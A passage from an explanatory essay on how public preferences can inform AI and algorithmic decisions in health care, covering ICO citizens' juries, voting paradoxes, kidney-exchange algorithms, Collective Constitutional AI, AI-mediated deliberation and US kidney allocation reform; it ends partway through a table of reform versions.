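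Senior industry executives gave the ICO another reason for doubt at one of three meetings in March 2019. They suggested that explaining AI decisions was achievable, and that some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. This is useful evidence because the executives knew their own budgets, but it covers AI systems in general rather than the most accurate diagnostic ones. Cost can also create a real trade-off for a hospital, since money spent on explanations is not available for care.

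One way to get both accuracy and explanation is to add an explanation to an opaque model. The ICO's *Part 2*, the technical part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, covers supplementary tools that partly reveal how such "black box" systems work. Such a tool might estimate how much each finding contributed to a diagnosis. But the estimate can be wrong, and a doctor who relies on it might give a patient a clear reason that played little part in the result. Rudin objected for this reason to using such explanations for important decisions.

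Van der Veer and colleagues suggest showing doctors the results of a simple model and a complex one side by side. When the two agree, the doctor has an accurate result and reasons for it, though the reasons come from the simple model. The hospital's two systems would disagree on at least 28 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, and the doctor would have to decide which to believe. This would limit the trade-off to a small group of patients but not remove it, and the hospital would have to pay for both systems.

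As of 2026, the UK government's framework still treats the conflict between accuracy and explanation as real for some forms of machine learning. To find out whether it faces this conflict, a hospital should test the best simple model on its own patients before asking the public how much accuracy to give up.

### From the juries to the regulator's guidance

In 2018 the UK government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute for guidance on explaining AI decisions, and the ICO helped commission the juries to inform that guidance. The two bodies published it in May 2020, according to the ICO's *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*.

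Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that entitling people to explanations in all circumstances might go against citizens' preferences and interests, and that policymakers should consider different rules for different sectors. The regulator, the ICO, adopted the idea that context matters. Its guidance chapter *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affect what people want from an explanation: the sector, the impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. It attributes these factors to research with the public. The chapter suggests that a patient may prefer to know what a diagnosis means for them and whether the system is reliable, while people are more likely to want evidence of fairness where bias is a concern.

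The regulator did not follow the majority, who were willing to go without any explanation in medicine. Its guidance tells organisations to explain the basic reasons for a decision, and who is responsible for it, whenever a system affects people, even if it only recommends a product. The juries therefore had more influence on which explanations should come first than on whether to give them.

The regulator's reading of the votes was defensible. Jurors had chosen between degrees of one kind of explanation, an account of the system's reasoning. They hadn't rejected information about who is responsible or how well the system had performed in tests, and a patient could still be told that System C was 95% accurate. The regulator had also admitted that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy, so it had reason not to turn an 86% vote into a general exemption.

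The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. It came under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In March 2026 the ICO issued a narrower draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and involve no meaningful human judgement.

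For those decisions, the draft requires organisations to tell people about "the specific aspects of their case that influenced it" (quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, 2026). A hospital that let System C diagnose strokes with no doctor involved would probably struggle to comply, even though 31 of the 36 jurors chose that system. The requirement wouldn't apply if a doctor considered the system's output and made the decision.

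The draft will feed into a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator, the ICO, to prepare the code, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The code was still to come on 13 November, according to the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Courts will have to take the final code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

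## What to do when the public disagrees

Some patients will prefer the hospital's opaque system and others the explainable one, however carefully researchers describe them. The hospital can at least follow the majority when there are only two options, but with three or more there may be no majority view, because many people's preferences don't always combine into one ranking.

### How majority votes can go round in a circle

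Suppose the hospital finds a third product, which keeps every patient's records on the hospital's own computers. It is less accurate than the opaque system and explains less than the explainable one, so its only advantage is privacy. Three patients on an advisory panel rank what matters to them.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accuracy | Explanation | Privacy |
| Ben | Explanation | Privacy | Accuracy |
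| Chloe | Privacy | Accuracy | Explanation |

The panel votes on each pair. Accuracy beats explanation by two votes to one, because Ana and Chloe prefer it. Explanation beats privacy with votes from Ana and Ben, but privacy beats accuracy with votes from Ben and Chloe. The panel therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each patient does. Whichever product the hospital buys, two of the three patients would have preferred the same alternative.

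The chair of the panel could exploit this by holding a vote between two options, then a second vote between the winner and the third option. If the panel starts with accuracy and explanation, accuracy wins and then loses to privacy. If it starts with explanation and privacy, explanation wins and then loses to accuracy. The option introduced last always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order.

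Changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest-sounding conditions at once. The rule must give a consistent group ranking whatever people's own rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. How the group ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person may get their way every time, whatever the others think.

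Points systems, for example, break the condition about pairs. Suppose five patients each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three rank accuracy first, then explanation, then privacy. The other two rank explanation first, then privacy, then accuracy. Explanation wins with seven points to accuracy's six. If the hospital takes the private product off the ballot, accuracy beats explanation by three votes to two. A manager could therefore change the winner by adding a product that no patient ranks first.

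The public's judgements can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. Majority votes can't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, if people's preferences fit a single scale, such as from most to least cautious, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. It doesn't apply if a hospital measures strength of feeling, but the hospital then has to decide how to compare one patient's strong preference with another's. Either way, what counts as "the public's values" depends partly on how people's preferences are combined.

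### Averaging everyone's choices

The simplest method is to pool everyone's choices and act on the overall pattern. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a driverless-car study published by Awad and colleagues in 2018. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) lists the nine preferences it found, in order of strength. The three strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The list also includes weaker preferences for sparing the law-abiding over law-breakers, people of high social status over those of low status, and people of healthy weight over the overweight.

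Awad and colleagues argued that the three strongest preferences could be a basis for policy. That cut-off excludes the preference based on social status, but only because it was weaker. Pooling people's answers measures how strong a preference is, but can't show whether it rests on a good reason or a prejudice. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, this is why it would be a mistake to follow people's preferences blindly.

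Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, went beyond pooling by building the result into an algorithm. Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between such pairs, using an algorithm to look for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, the algorithm needs a way to choose between them.

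In 2016 and 2017, the researchers surveyed members of the public on how to break the ties. They first asked 100 online workers which features of patients morally ought to count in a kidney policy and which ought not to. They named age 80 times as a feature that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not to, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

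To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. If patients *i* and *j* have scores *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub>, the probability that someone chooses *i* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>)

This is the logit formula from choice experiments with *p* in place of exp(*V*). The healthy young patient had a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission had 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1/1.236, or 81% of people, would choose the healthy one. This doesn't mean they think one life is worth four times as much as the other, because a slight preference produces a large gap in scores when nearly everyone shares it.

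The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions with that number, it picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and adapted algorithms each found a match for about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

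Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. A narrow majority can therefore have nearly the same effect as an overwhelming one, which matters for minorities. If 60% of people would favour the younger of two patients, the younger patient wins every tie between them, rather than 60% of them. The 40% who disagree have no influence on the result.

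*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up that reused the survey data, addresses differing preferences. A weighted lottery could reflect them by giving the older patient a 40% chance. The minority's view would then have some influence, though two patients with identical records could get different results.

Averaging can't settle a dispute over whether a feature should count at all. People who say that a policy should ignore age want it to have a weight of zero, but averaging zero with any positive weight still makes age count. Freedman and colleagues dropped features that more people rejected than accepted, but this still lets the majority decide. They don't recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange, which would need to consider more than two ages and involve expert advice and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

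### Keeping only what every group accepts

Another approach is to look for statements that people on different sides can all support. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used this approach to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model learns to prefer responses that fit them. Anthropic's staff had written the company's existing constitution.

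The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After voting on 30, they could add their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful or irrelevant.

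Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

Score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be kept. The threshold was chosen only because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. If 95% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.43 and fails, even though about 78% of all participants support it. Either group can block a statement, because none can pass unless at least 72.3% of each group agrees.

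A minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 5% of each group is blind, and every blind person opposes a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) includes the objection that the process is a kind of majority rule. That objection is too harsh about how the two opinion groups treated each other, but it is fair about smaller minorities within them.

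After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a particularly large improvement on disability. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

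The process is least useful for trade-offs. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, gives examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model could have used either to decide a hard case. The final constitution includes a principle favoring the most helpful response and another favoring the response that least invades privacy, but it doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

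The hospital would have the same problem. Its patients would probably endorse both "the system should be accurate" and "the system should explain its results". If they were as evenly split as the British survey respondents on which matters more, neither priority would pass, and the hospital would again have a code that lists both.

Companies have continued to ask the public about chatbots. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes further investment in public feedback. OpenAI has also released scoring guides for chatbot responses based on the survey participants' views. It warns that the scores depend on the questions asked, the population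 surveyed and how the answers are combined.

In a survey of Americans' views on AI, Anthropic found that people broadly agreed on most topics and differed mainly in how strongly they felt. If that is also true of views on how chatbots should behave, agree-or-disagree votes miss most of the difference. Many people who mildly support a statement can outvote a few who strongly oppose it.

### Offering more than one system

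If people want different things from a chatbot, companies could offer different chatbots. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what 1,649 US adults wanted with how 23 language models behaved across five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity.

Each scenario made participants choose between two of the five values, so they couldn't rate all five highly. In one, a user with little in savings and no other job wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The chatbot can either talk through the finances and alternatives before helping, which the researchers counted as helpfulness, or write the letter as requested, which they counted as autonomy. Ten scenarios covered every pair of values. Each appeared twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and a choice counted only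 if the participant made it both times.

The researchers gave the models the same scenarios in 21 wordings, or 420 questions per model. They tested 27 models and kept the 23 that answered consistently enough. To measure how well a model suited a person, they multiplied the person's weight on each value by the model's weight on that value and added the results. A person's loss is the best possible score minus the best score any available model achieves.

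If a user gives autonomy a weight of 0.4, safety 0.3, honesty 0.2 and helpfulness 0.1, a system devoted entirely to autonomy would score 0.4. A system that gives autonomy 0.15, safety 0.4, honesty 0.2, helpfulness 0.15 and equity 0.1 would score 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.235. If no available system scores above 0.4, the user's loss from the second system is 0.4 − 0.235 = 0.165.

| Value people put first | Share of participants | Models that put it first | Average loss with the 23 models | Average loss with three systems, for safety, honesty and autonomy |
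|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 0.201 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 0.175 | 0.215 |
| Everyone | 100% | 23 | 0.140 | 0.032 |

More than a third of participants put helpfulness or autonomy first, but no model did. Competition between companies had not produced models with those priorities. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones, mostly in low-stakes cases.

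Three well-chosen systems would cut the average loss from 0.140 to 0.032, but people who put equity first would be worse off than they are now. Mitic and colleagues call the underlying problem a trilemma. A developer may want to offer only a few systems, give each user the one that suits them best, and serve every group about equally well. If the number of systems is small enough, the developer generally can't do all three.

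A different set of three would reduce the worst-off group's loss to 0.093 but raise the average loss from 0.032 to 0.045. The hospital's two careful teams disagreed about the same trade-off, since one wanted the greatest total benefit and the other to help those in most danger. Offering several systems therefore helps a minority only if someone decides to build one for it.

The figures depend on some debatable choices. Many people would say that the helpful response is to write the letter, not to talk the user out of it. Each value appeared in only four scenarios, so one answer could change which value a person seemed to put first. Under the formula, a system that gives all its weight to autonomy is ideal for someone who gives autonomy a weight of only 0.4, though Mitic and colleagues intend every system to meet a minimum standard for all users. They tested the models' default behaviour,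 which users can partly change with instructions.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the researchers selected them to span the range of political views, not to match the US population. The 32.6% who put safety first are therefore a share of this sample, not an estimate for the US, let alone other countries. Political identity was only weakly related to people's values, so offering a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot would do little to close the gap. The differences didn't fall on a single scale, as the most important dimension accounted for only 35% of the variation. This removes one reason to think that majority votes on these values wouldn't form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it doesn't prove that they would.

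Separate systems work best when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If the hospital could afford both diagnostic systems, it could let each patient pick one. But it needs a single rule for allocating organs, even if some patients would have chosen another. An older patient might choose a rule based on time spent waiting, and a younger one a rule based on expected years of life, but only one of them can receive a given kidney. Driverless cars and bail decisions raise the same problem, because one person's choice of rule puts other people at risk.

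### Deliberating with help from AI

When there has to be one rule, discussion may at least reduce the disagreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that uses language models to help small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

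Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if holding an election. The participants see the leading statements, rank them themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

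The system can combine rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that can find a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that 40 patients rank accuracy first, then explanation, then privacy. Another 35 rank explanation first, then privacy, then accuracy, and 25 rank privacy first, then accuracy, then explanation. Accuracy beats explanation by 65 to 35, explanation beats privacy by 75 to 25, and privacy beats accuracy by 60 to 40. When three options form a cycle, the method sets aside the weakest majority, so accuracy wins even though 60 patients prefer privacy to it. Arrow's theorem applies here too, so adding another statement to the list can change which of the others wins.

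In experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. But a model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and participants could exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to their views.

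Finding common ground is harder in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of 10, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. But a view held by one resident in ten would have only one supporter at a typical table, so it could disappear from nearly every table's statement before the statements are combined.

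In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, also tried giving each person an AI representative. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and wrote a policy. The simulated people were so easily satisfied with general wording that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a fixed budget between four priorities, and disagreements appeared once more money for one meant less for another.

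In the main experiment, 746 Americans worked on such budgets in three ways and rated their satisfaction out of 10. Satisfaction averaged 7.6 when people took part in a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an AI representative interviewed them and then joined the discussion for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. People rated the representative about as fair as speaking for themselves, though some still felt they had lost control, including one who felt "like my agent was steamrolled". No participant discussed anything with another human, so the study can't show whether representatives would work as well as a citizens' jury.

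A separate experiment raised a more serious concern about equality. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the researchers randomly varied the instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. They scored similarity as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities and the group gave each 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

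Agents gained influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or stated their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models, and those on Mistral Large had less. These advantages have nothing to do with the merit of a person's view, and they would favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can pay for a better one. In the experiment with real participants, people with less cooperative agents liked the process more, compared with speaking for themselves, than the average participant did, so many people might well choose such agents if they could. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how much each agent may say, but they haven't tested this.

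Neither kind of AI help can make the final decision when people still disagree. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine is meant to produce proposals that people can revise, approve or reject, not binding policies. A hospital could use it to draft options for its organ-allocation rule, but should ask for numbers from the start, such as how many years of waiting should count as much as one extra year of expected life. Otherwise, everyone might agree that the rule should "balance fairness and benefit" and still disagree about who gets the next kidney.

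## Whether public preferences can justify a decision

Suppose 60% of the patients the hospital consults think one extra year of expected life should count as much as one year of waiting for a kidney. A sceptic can accept that figure and still ask why it should matter, because a rule isn't right just because most people prefer it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the extreme example of the Nazis, whose actions were wrong even if their society endorsed them.

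The sceptic can also argue that the survey result adds nothing whether or not the 60% have good reasons for their view. If they do, the hospital should act on those reasons, however many people hold the view. If they don't, the size of the majority can't make up for the missing reasons. An older patient who asks why a younger one got the kidney wants a reason that concerns the two of them, and "most people prefer it" only describes what other people think.

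### From a preference to an "ought"

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. A survey shows what people prefer, so it can't by itself establish what the hospital should do.

But nobody has to rely on the survey alone. A preference can be one premise beside a moral one:

1. Once informed, most patients would accept 28 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 in return for explanations.
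2. When every remaining option respects people's rights and careful reasoning doesn't settle the choice, a public hospital ought to follow its patients' informed judgement.
3. The hospital therefore ought to buy the explainable system.

The argument is valid, and Hume's point doesn't affect it, because the second premise already contains an "ought". A sceptic therefore has to attack that premise. It is supported by the fact that patients bear the consequences, and that managers would otherwise impose their own weights. The premise also answers the dilemma, in which the hospital's two careful teams had good reasons for favouring different systems. But it covers only such cases. If the reasons clearly favour one system, a majority preference for the other doesn't change that.

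Public judgements can also serve as evidence about what is right, through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and confident judgements until they fit together.

Most people might judge that a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old who has waited equally long. The principle that kidneys should go wherever they add the most years of life would explain this judgment. But that principle would also put women ahead of men if women live longer on average, and it would leave some older patients with almost no chance of a transplant. If people firmly reject both results, the principle has to change. A revised version might ignore sex and use expected survival only to decide who gets the longest-lasting kidneys.

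In this method, the majority's judgement is evidence rather than the final decision, so a better-supported principle can overturn it. The weakness is that a consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong, because a widely shared prejudice may fit with people's other beliefs.

Asking more people can make a majority view stronger or weaker evidence of what is right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the figure falls to about 16%. So a large majority is good evidence only if there is a right answer and people don't share a bias that leads them away from it.

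### When the majority discriminates

In the Moral Machine, an online study of whom a driverless car should spare, participants preferred to save people of high social status. If a public preference could justify a rule by itself, cars should spare an executive before a homeless person. Anyone who defends using public values has to explain why cars should not follow this preference.

Under limits based on rights, the hospital or government excludes certain grounds for treating people differently before it consults the public, so a majority of any size cannot justify using them.

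Someone still has to decide which grounds to exclude. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines discrimination as treating cases differently without a significant enough moral difference between them. A defender of the status preference might claim that the executive's greater contribution to the economy is such a difference. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) offers a reply that doesn't depend on economics. It holds that people who object to discrimination often object to a policy's public meaning, which is that some people are worth less than others. A car that spared executives would have that meaning even if executives did contribute more.

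Age is a harder case than social status, and rights don't settle it as neatly. A rule that favours young patients might express the view that old people matter less, or only the view that a kidney should work for as long as possible. The law also gives older Americans fairly weak protection. Eidelson notes that the US Supreme Court does not count them among the groups whose unequal treatment requires especially strict justification under the Constitution.

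The sceptic can add that majorities also helped write the laws that protect minorities. They did, but a law against discrimination binds a majority before it knows which cases will come up, and courts can enforce it when the majority would like an exception. The protection is imperfect, especially for groups the law leaves out, but it is much better than voting on each case.

### People who are uninformed or resigned

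A preference may rest on a mistake, such as the belief that an AI system never misses a tumour. It may also be what philosophers call "adaptive", meaning that people have learned to want only what they think they can get.

When the English jurors chose the unexplained system for diagnosing strokes, one of their arguments was that doctors don't usually explain how they reach a diagnosis. That could be a sensible view of what matters in an emergency, but it could also come from years of hurried appointments. If so, the votes partly reflect what patients have learned to put up with. Researchers could test this by comparing patients whose doctors explain a lot with those whose doctors explain very little.

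The usual reply is that people should deliberate before they answer. Deliberation can correct factual mistakes, and a patient used to poor treatment may expect more after meeting someone who is treated better. But Tessler and colleagues note that structured deliberation takes so much time that groups with more resources can dominate it. They also describe a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a process struggles to combine all three of equality, mass participation and careful thought. A national vote gives everyone an equal say but doesn't make anyone study the question. Online forums can combine discussion with mass participation, but organised groups may take them over. A citizens' jury offers equality and careful thought, but only to a few dozen people.

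Digital platforms haven't solved the problem. Reber (2025) argues in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that much of what engineers have built for online participation amounts to "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

People who are resigned to expecting nothing from a hospital are also unlikely to accept its invitation to take part. The hospital could pay participants and hold meetings in dialysis clinics, but it would still miss some of the people whose low expectations matter most.

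Dismissing a preference as adaptive also carries a risk. A patient may think carefully and still not want explanations. If the hospital ignores that preference, it replaces the patient's judgement with its own.

### Steered questions and token consultation

Whoever writes the question can influence the answer. For example, a hospital that asks patients which of two AI systems to buy has already decided to buy one. Managers can also sign a contract first and then justify it by quoting whichever survey result supports it.

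*Kidney Allocation Concepts* (OPTN/UNOS, 2008) is a milder example of steering, from the United States. It asked the public about the benefits and limitations of three concepts that the national transplant network's kidney committee had already chosen. The most important was to rank patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant. The committee also invited other ideas, so people could object to the whole plan, but it did not directly ask whether expected survival should count at all.

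In *Voices in the Code* (2022), a book on this reform, David Robinson borrows the disability rights slogan "Nothing about us without us" and argues that no algorithm with high stakes for society should go ahead without public participation. In *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !*, a review of the book, Le Clainche-Piel (2024) suggests that "Nothing for them without them" would be more accurate, because participation was limited to a few representatives whom institutions recognised. Le Clainche-Piel also thinks that such participation helps AI professionals win acceptance for their technology as much as it promotes social justice.

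Two safeguards would make steering harder. An independent body could approve the question and the evidence, and the hospital could be required to publish a response to each main point, stating what it changed or why it refused, before it signed anything. The hospital could still reject everything patients said, but it would have to give reasons that patients, journalists and courts could examine.

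Neither safeguard is complete, because the hospital might appoint a sympathetic overseer or write polished excuses. A more practical check is to ask whether any answer from the public could have changed the decision. If the contract was already in force when the hospital consulted the public, the consultation could not have affected the decision.

### Reasons for the patient who doesn't get the kidney

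Even a majority that is well informed and has not been steered may lack the authority to waive something the hospital owes to each individual. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that each individual is owed an explanation when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources.

They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. London compares opaque systems to drugs such as aspirin and lithium and says that demanding explanations could make some systems less accurate.

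Rueda and colleagues distinguish between judging an allocation by its outcomes and judging it by its procedure. Accuracy matters most for outcomes, such as how many lives are saved or how many years of healthy life are produced. A procedure is fair only if it is free of bias, people can see how it works, and somebody can answer for the decision. Rueda and colleagues argue that an unexplainable system threatens all three conditions.

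By contrast, 33 of the 36 English jurors chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys. One juror compared transplant patients to lottery winners. But people accept a lottery without an explanation because every ticket has the same chance and anyone can watch the draw, whereas a matching system favours some patients on purpose. The comparison also leaves out the patients who didn't get a kidney, who are the most likely to want reasons.

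London's comparison with aspirin has a similar weakness. When aspirin helps one patient, nobody else loses anything, but a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to another. A patient who does not get the kidney can reasonably ask what made the other person's claim stronger.

In the jurors' defence, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests that patients need justification more than explanation. They want assurance that a decision serves values they endorse and rests on good research, not an account of how the machine works. A hospital could also test an opaque system for bias by comparing how often different groups get kidneys, and make a named doctor responsible for each decision.

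These measures help a lot, but they don't fully justify the decision to a patient who lost out. No one can tell from figures for whole groups that the system ranked one person too low because their record wrongly listed diabetes. Justifying an allocation decision to someone who lost out means showing why their own claim was weaker, which requires some explanation. If the hospital owes each patient that explanation, 33 jurors can't waive it for them, though patients could waive it for themselves.

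The jurors' strongest argument is that patients might well agree to the system before they knew who would lose by it, because better matching gives the average patient a better chance of a kidney that lasts. Patients for whom the system works badly might not agree.

The hospital could meet most of both demands by separating prediction from allocation. An opaque model could estimate how long each kidney would last in each patient, while a published rule set the weight given to that estimate relative to waiting time. A patient who was not given a kidney could see the rule, their scores and any errors in their record, though not why the model made its estimate. Rueda and colleagues leave room for arrangements like this, since they offer guidance for people considering unexplainable systems rather than calling for a ban on them.

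None of this requires the hospital to buy the explainable diagnostic system. The argument from competing claims applies much more to allocating kidneys than to reading scans, because diagnosing one patient doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed.

### Accepting a decision one thinks is wrong

A decision is correct if the best reasons support it, and legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they think it is mistaken. Someone who votes for the losing side in a fair election can think the voters chose badly and still accept that the winner should govern. Similarly, a patient might think the opaque system is a mistake but accept it because the hospital listened, gave its reasons and followed its published limits.

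This distinction weakens the sceptic's case. A fair vote can give the minority a reason to accept a rule, even though majority support may not make the rule correct. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent".

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other people makes people who lose a vote more willing to accept the result. They recruited 181 people in the US through Prolific and asked them to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether the proposal had passed, always giving the result that went against the participant's vote.

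The experiment randomly varied two things. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views. Separately, about half saw a chart that arranged other participants by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear clips of their voice.

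The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations among people who hadn't had the interview (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01). That would put the average person who saw the display above roughly three-quarters of those who didn't. Understanding of how the group had reached the decision rose by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, with much weaker evidence of any effect (0.04 to 0.64).

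People trusted the decision more, but their support for the policies themselves barely changed. This is what one would expect if legitimacy and correctness are separate.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it had no clear effect on trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust, to about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. A hospital that interviews patients at length and then decides against them may face the same reaction.

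In follow-up interviews, participants wanted to know who had voted and how, and why a proposal had passed or failed. One made the sceptic's point, complaining that majority support was "not a reason" and that nobody had said whether the policy would be good for business.

The study measured whether people saw the process as legitimate, which doesn't establish that it was. To make the results believable, the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the average predicted support matched the result they had fixed in advance. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means trust rose in a process whose outcome participants could not have changed. A hospital could use a similar display to make patients accept a contract it had already signed. The stakes were also much lower than in deciding who gets a kidney, since no real wage or job depended on the votes.

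### How consultation changed US kidney allocation

The American kidney reform is a real case in which people lost something important after a long public process. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the national rules for allocating kidneys, and the law requires it to let the public comment on its medical criteria. Until 2014, the rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. As a result, kidneys that could have lasted decades often went to people who died within a few years, while young people received kidneys that wore out, so they needed another transplant.

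The network began a review in 2003 and considered three main versions of a new rule.

| Version | How it would allocate kidneys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant (2008) | Rank patients largely by how much longer they would live with a transplant than on dialysis, with credit for time on dialysis | Dropped after transplant programmes called it too complex |
| Age matching (2011) | Give priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age for most kidneys | Dropped as possible age discrimination |
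| Longevity matching (2012) | Offer the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adults likely to live longest, and rely mainly on waiting time for the rest | Took effect in late 2014 |

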